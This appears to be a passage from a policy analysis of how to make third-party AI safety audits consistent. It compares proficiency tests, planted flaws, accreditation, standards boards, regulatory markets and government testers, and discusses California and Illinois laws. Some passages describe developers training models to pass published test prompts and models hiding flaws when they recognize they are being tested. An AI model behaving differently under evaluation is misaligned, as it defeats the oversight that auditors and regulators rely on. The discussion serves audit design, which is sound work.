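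Insurance could help expose such weaknesses. If certified agents cause losses, the insurer has to pay and can compare the claims with the audits. As with credit ratings and defaults, this feedback will work best for frequent failures, such as an agent giving customers the wrong refunds.

SOC reports show the risk of relying on the accountants' brand. A Journal of Accountancy podcast (2026) describes how technology vendors that promise "fast and easy" reports have raised concerns about credibility. All SOC reports are supposed to follow the AICPA's detailed professional standards, so those standards have not been enough to keep quality uniform. The AICPA is also revising the criteria behind SOC 2 and is taking comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Companies may therefore get their first joint certificates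 while half of the standard is changing.

### Comparing the tools

Peer review has the best evidence of making inspectors agree more, but that evidence comes from restaurant inspections. In AI, the clearest improvement in agreement is still in the institutes' math scores, and it came from comparing results and tracing the differences. Both approaches require auditors to look at the same case, which accreditation, assurance levels and checklists don't. None of these tools removes a developer's incentive to pick the most lenient auditor, so they would probably work better if auditors were also assigned randomly and paid centrally.

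| Tool | Level of disagreement it reaches | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proficiency tests** | Measurement; also procedure and pass marks if auditors use their own methods and give a verdict | Comparing results cut a gap in AI math scores from over six points to 0.2, but a nine-point reading gap remained | A shared model, a reference value and time to trace differences |
| **Planted flaws** | Procedure and final findings, including errors all auditors share | Three of four teams found one hidden objective, which measures performance but not improvement | Many altered models, kept secure and regularly replaced |
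| **Peer review** | Measurement and pass marks; procedure when auditors copy good habits | A randomized trial found less variation among food inspectors, though much remained | About a tenth of inspectors' capacity in the trial; in AI, a second team with access |
| **Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006** | Criteria and scope of management audits; not tests of models | Indirect and discouraging: notified bodies stayed uneven after stricter approval | Fees, staff training and repeated assessments |
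| **AI Assurance Levels** | Scope and access, mainly by explaining differences | A proposal; the top two levels are not yet feasible | Rises steeply with the level |
| **AEF-1** | None directly; makes evaluators' circumstances easier to compare | METR uses it, but answers can omit relevant ties | Low |
| **AIUC-1** | Criteria and procedure for business AI agents | Counts of tests, which don't measure agreement between assessors | Hundreds of tests for a product and frequent updates |

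## Should the state prescribe the tests or certify the testers?

Proficiency tests, planted flaws and peer review only help if competing auditors take part, so somebody needs the authority to require them to. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about who should have that authority. Some want agreed testing standards before a state recognizes any auditor, while others would recognize auditors now and develop standards from their work. Other proposals would create a permanent board to write audit methods, or have government staff test the most advanced models.

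### Standards first

In July 2025, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told a state Senate committee that AB 1405, the registry bill, was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing, the Chamber warned that a registry without clear standards would promote inconsistent audits and distrust. This worry is reasonable because customers could take a listing as a sign of quality despite the registry's disclaimer, and Auditors A and B would have the same listing.

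The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and EY, made the argument more fully in a letter opposing SB 813. It argued that auditors' methods differ with the type of system, the risk and the purpose of the audit, so a state that designates some auditors as expert may favor their methods before anybody knows whether those methods are good. The bill also didn't require applicants to have minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. The Alliance wants California to build on international standards so that its rules don't diverge from those elsewhere. TechNet, another trade group, told the Assembly committee that Ohio and Connecticut were already pursuing different plans.

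Europe's experience with notified bodies suggests that the Alliance is right to worry about approving auditors without clear criteria, but its remedy is less convincing. On August 24, 2026, the day before the letter, legislators removed the commission that would have written California's standards, and the Alliance welcomed the change. The Chamber had also objected to the commission, arguing that established standards organizations bring together thousands of experts over many years. But AI models can change a great deal in one year, and Europe's standards organizations have missed their deadline for the AI Act.

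Existing international standards don't fill the gap either. The Alliance counts more than 20 from one committee, but the best known, ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't cover how to test a model. The Alliance also recommends that companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems instead of relying on outside audits. That would prevent disagreement among auditors, but only because each company would judge its own systems.

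### Auditors first

Supporters of the California laws accept that standards are lacking but think the state can start with the auditors. AB 1405's backers told the 2025 hearing that the bill didn't require anyone to get an audit and would only make auditors accountable. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, makes a similar case for that bill, which the AI policy group Fathom sponsored. His *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a voluntary, flexible framework in which auditors must show expertise, independence and credible methods while working groups identify suitable standards.

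One argument for this order is that people may need to try some audits before they can write good standards. The Assembly committee quotes Anthropic as arguing in 2024 that the right standards for testing AI weren't obvious, and that the way to find them was to build a prototype system and learn from it. Accounting developed in roughly this order, since US law required audits about 15 years before accountants adopted general standards.

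But we learn little about consistency from experience unless somebody compares the auditors' findings, and neither California law provides for that. The IVOs' yearly summaries will show that Auditors A and B work differently, but not how often this changes a finding.

Auditors can also develop early habits that suit their clients. In *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. If auditors learn mainly which findings annoy their clients, more experience won't necessarily make them better.

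### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to work out how. Every company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would monitor the regulators and could revoke the license of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

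Suppose a state decides that AI agents may make no more than one fraudulent payment in 100,000. One private regulator makes its clients pass a simulated attack every week, while another requires a person to approve its clients' large transfers. The state can count the fraudulent payments, so nobody has to know in advance which rule works better. If the approvals don't keep fraud within the limit, the regulator that relies on them has to change its rule or lose its license.

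The first version of SB 813 to address AI, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, resembled Hadfield and Clark's plan. But it offered legal protection to developers who used a private certifier, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require developers to use licensed regulators.

Regulatory markets could make companies' results more consistent without making auditors' methods more consistent, as long as the state can measure the results. For biological weapons, the state can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so it would have to judge the private regulators by their methods and so need its own view of which methods are good enough. Companies could also shop for a lenient regulator, as drivers apparently do with emissions stations. The state would notice the leniency in the fraud example, but with a rare disaster it might find out too late.

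### People, processes or firms?

The UK government has compared three ways to certify testers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which includes auditing, and estimates that they employ 12,500 people. It concludes that the quality of their services is unclear. Some companies already offered or held certifications, but no organization accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, had issued any of them.

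| | What the scheme approves | Expected benefit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Professional certification or registration** | A person's skills and knowledge | Customers can find qualified staff | Too little training, and no settled definition of the profession |
| **Process certification** | A particular procedure, such as a bias audit | More consistent services across firms | New standards; slow, costly certificates that are hard to update |
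| **Accreditation** | A firm's competence and impartiality | A credible mark that may help firms work abroad | Few standards to assess firms against |

The department favored professional certification or registration in the near term and considered the market too immature to benefit fully from the other two options. It also thought that setting up a regulated industry body might be premature.

Process certification would improve consistency the most, because it is the only one of the three that examines how an auditor carries out a particular test. The department acknowledged this advantage but warned that certificates could create a false impression of consensus. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took an average of six months to a year. A hacking test might be out of date by the time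 it was certified.

Certifying testers is easier to start than prescribing tests, but would probably do less to make findings agree. Studies in which many teams analyzed the same data found little sign that expertise explained the spread in results, so two auditors with the same qualification could still reach different findings. A qualification could still exclude people who don't know how to run a test at all. Certifying an auditor's process would show only that the auditor performs a given test properly, and two auditors certified for different tests could still disagree.

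The Starmer government, which published the roadmap and has since left office, also promised a consortium of industry and professional bodies and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. According to BCS, the chartered institute for IT, the consortium's first-year tasks were to include a code of ethics and a skills framework. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. This work should help customers judge auditors' qualifications and management, but it doesn't settle which tests auditors should run.

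### A standing board for audit methods

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that even a good list of standards will not be enough. Different groups are producing inconsistent standards that quickly go out of date, and auditors can't easily tell which ones fit a given system. Standards written by the industry lack credibility, while ordinary regulation tends to become rigid and obstructive. They therefore propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising the standards and consulting the people AI affects. They cite aviation, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals and financial accounting as fields with comparable practices.

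The board would not have to prescribe one test for every audit. Manheim and colleagues distinguish standards for AI systems from standards for audits, and think different models and uses need different audit methods. For biological weapons, for example, a board might require auditors to test a version of the model without refusal training and to allow at least ten attempts per task. It could let auditors choose the tasks, and raise the minimum if later models needed more attempts to demonstrate their capabilities. Auditor A would then have to work somewhat more like Auditor B.

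The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported SB 813's commission for similar reasons. It told the Assembly committee that technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before anyone implemented them, whereas a standing body could update them.

Keeping standards current takes a lot of work, though. The bill would have required the commission to review its standards at least once a year, but the committee proposed changing this to "regularly" so that the commission wouldn't spend all its time on reviews. The Chamber of Commerce asked whether the standards would go through California's normal rulemaking process, with public notice and comment. That process lets outsiders object, but it would slow every revision. The committee's staff suggested that specialist working groups could draft standards for the commission to adopt, which would partly answer the complaint that seven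 people couldn't know enough.

Frequent revision also makes it harder to compare results from year to year. If a developer's failure rate falls from 6% to 3% just after the board changes the test, readers can't tell whether the model improved or the test got easier. The board could avoid this by having auditors run the old and new tests side by side for a year, though that would cost more.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US brokers. The companies have expertise and models that a new public board would struggle to get. But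 they would also help write the tests that their own models have to pass, which is why Manheim and colleagues distrust industry-led standards.

### Government testers

Some proposals would have the state run tests as well as set rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by the developer and by qualified third parties.

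Microsoft argues that these models may have new and poorly understood capabilities, and that the government's expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing them. A private auditor might be alarmed by a model's detailed instructions for making a weapon, while a government scientist with access to secret research would know that a crucial step is wrong. The auditor might also dismiss instructions that would work, which is more dangerous. Government evaluators also have no clients to lose, and a developer couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

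However, a single government tester is consistent partly because there is no second tester to disagree with it. If its test has a blind spot, as the US government's facial recognition tests once did, every developer's model benefits from the same mistake. Government testers can also disagree with each other, which the UK, US and Singapore institutes discovered when they compared scores. And they can come under political pressure, as the overseer of US financial auditors recently has.

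The government could also require tests without running them itself. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that qualified third parties test frontier models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, according to the Assembly committee's account, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. The government would have much the same power over releases as under Microsoft's plan, but a model's result could depend on which third party tested it.

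### Can developers train for the test?

Developers can train a model to pass a mandated test without making it safer on other prompts. Suppose a regulator publishes 500 dangerous prompts and allows harmful answers to no more than 2% of them. A model gives harmful answers to 30 of them, or 6%. Its developer trains it to refuse 400 of the prompts and changes nothing else. If the remaining 100 are typical, the model now gives harmful answers to six of the 500, or 1.2%. It passes, but it still gives harmful answers to 6% of new prompts.

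Developers can accidentally train a model on test prompts if the prompts are published and end up in the training text. Every auditor would then get the same reassuring score, so checking whether auditors agree wouldn't reveal the problem.

Keeping the prompts secret helps, but a developer may see them when an auditor sends them to its model. Suppose a regulator draws 500 prompts at random for each test from a secret bank of 5,000. A developer that releases ten models in a year and records each test will see 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the bank. The regulator could retire every prompt after one use, but then it would need 5,000 new ones each year for this developer alone. Better security could make the prompts last longer. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments that could let an auditor test a model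 without either side revealing its secrets.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. Broken tasks like those in the joint hacking exercise could go unnoticed for years, so a regulator would need independent reviewers with permission to see the test. Publishing retired prompts, except dangerous ones, would let everyone else check their quality.

A regulator could instead prescribe how to build a test and let each auditor write new prompts. It might specify the topics, the number of prompts, the number of attempts and the definition of a harmful answer. Developers would find it much harder to train their models for such a test, but one auditor's prompts may be more difficult than another's, so some of the inconsistency would return. The regulator could limit this inconsistency by having all auditors include a small set of secret common prompts, which would show how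 much of a difference in scores came from the prompts.

### When do varied methods find more flaws?

The best argument against a single mandated method is that different methods find different things. Suppose that a group of models has 100 serious flaws and that each of two tests catches 60 of them. If the tests are independent, meaning that a flaw missed by one is no harder than usual for the other to catch, the results will look like this on average:

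| | Second test catches the flaw | Second test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **First test catches the flaw** | 36 | 24 |
| **First test misses it** | 24 | 16 |

Only 16 flaws escape both tests, so together the tests catch 84%:

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84

That gain depends on someone seeing both results. If each developer hires one auditor at random, the auditors catch only 60% of the flaws. If developers could commission both tests and publish only the more favorable report, the public would learn about a flaw only when both tests caught it, which happens for 36% of flaws. Two methods can therefore do much better or much worse than one mandated test, depending on who controls the results.

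Real tests also share weaknesses. Suppose 20 of the 100 flaws never appear when a model recognizes that it is being tested, and it recognizes both tests. Each test catches 60 of the other 80, or 75%. If the tests are independent on those 80, together they catch 80 × (1 − 0.25²) = 75, instead of the 84 they would catch if they were independent on all 100. Adding more tests that the model recognizes could bring the total close to 80 but not above it. A realistic test that the model doesn't recognize would add more than several more tests like the ones auditors already run.

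Pooling also produces more false alarms. If two tests each wrongly flag 10% of sound models, and their errors are independent, 19% of sound models will trigger at least one false alarm. Someone then has to investigate the alarms, or developers will learn to ignore them.

Variety in tests is especially useful against flaws that several developers share. Suppose five developers' models have the same flaw, and a mandated test has a 60% chance of being able to detect it. If it can't, all five models pass. If five auditors use independent tests, each with the same 60% chance, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But the other four developers benefit only if they learn about the flaw. Illinois will publish redacted reports, and the developer may redact the details that would help its competitors look for the same problem.

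A regulator could combine mandated and varied methods if auditors have time for both. It could require a common test so that readers can compare models. It could also require each auditor to look for flaws in its own way and report its findings to a body that sees every auditor's results. The common test would have to stay small, or auditors would spend their whole budget on it.

### Acting too early or too late

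GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California should carry out its frontier AI law, describes an evidence dilemma in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. According to the report, there is merit in getting companies to disclose evidence about their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify it.

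New York's hiring law shows how an early standard can lock in a poor measure, since the comparison of scores it prescribes can miss disparities among the top applicants. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law as an example of a mandate that appears too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessments could miss the most important risks, or protect companies more than the public.

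Waiting to prescribe tests can also lock in early auditing practices. Illinois will require audits from January 2028, whether or not testing standards have been agreed by then. In the meantime, auditors will sell services, train staff and write reports. If most early audits consist of reading documents, a later auditor could cite them as evidence of "generally accepted" practice. A regulator that then wanted deeper tests would have to persuade companies to pay for something they had never needed.

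Mistakes in an early standard do less damage if the standard is a minimum with an expiry date. Suppose a regulator requires at least ten attempts at each dangerous task, and the rule lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it. If ten turns out to be too few, auditors can do more immediately, and the regulator has a reason to look at the evidence before renewing. The minimum could still become the norm, since developers have little reason to pay for extra tests, but ten attempts would still be better than Auditor A's single attempt.

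### What California's expert group recommended

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on California's AI safety laws. CalMatters reported in October that the group would consider whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies and set standards for an adequate AI audit. Its members included Hadfield, the co-author of the regulatory markets proposal, and Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office.

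Under recommendations released on November 18, California would set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This combines the standards-first and auditors-first positions and would reverse California's decision to leave audits voluntary. The state would also gain the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

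Baseline standards for companies would give auditors common criteria, but not necessarily common procedures. Illinois lacks common criteria because each developer writes its own safety plan. If the state required every developer to keep harmful answers below 2%, Auditors A and B would check the same limit but could still count failures differently. None of the headline recommendations defines an adequate audit.

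AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed the report and agreed that IVOs should first monitor steps toward recursive self-improvement. But if California adopted the proposed cap on the speed of improvement without specifying how to measure that speed, evaluators could disagree about whether a company had broken the law, as METR's differing estimates for Anthropic suggest.

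The report also leaves open who would select and pay the auditors. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who otherwise praised the report, pointed this out in the Governor of California's collection of reactions, *What they are saying* (2026). The report left that decision to the legislature, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests it could affect auditors' findings as much as the standards do.

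Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on standards and independent verification from January. An existing bill, the Assure Act, would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models, Washenko (2026) reported on December 7 in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.
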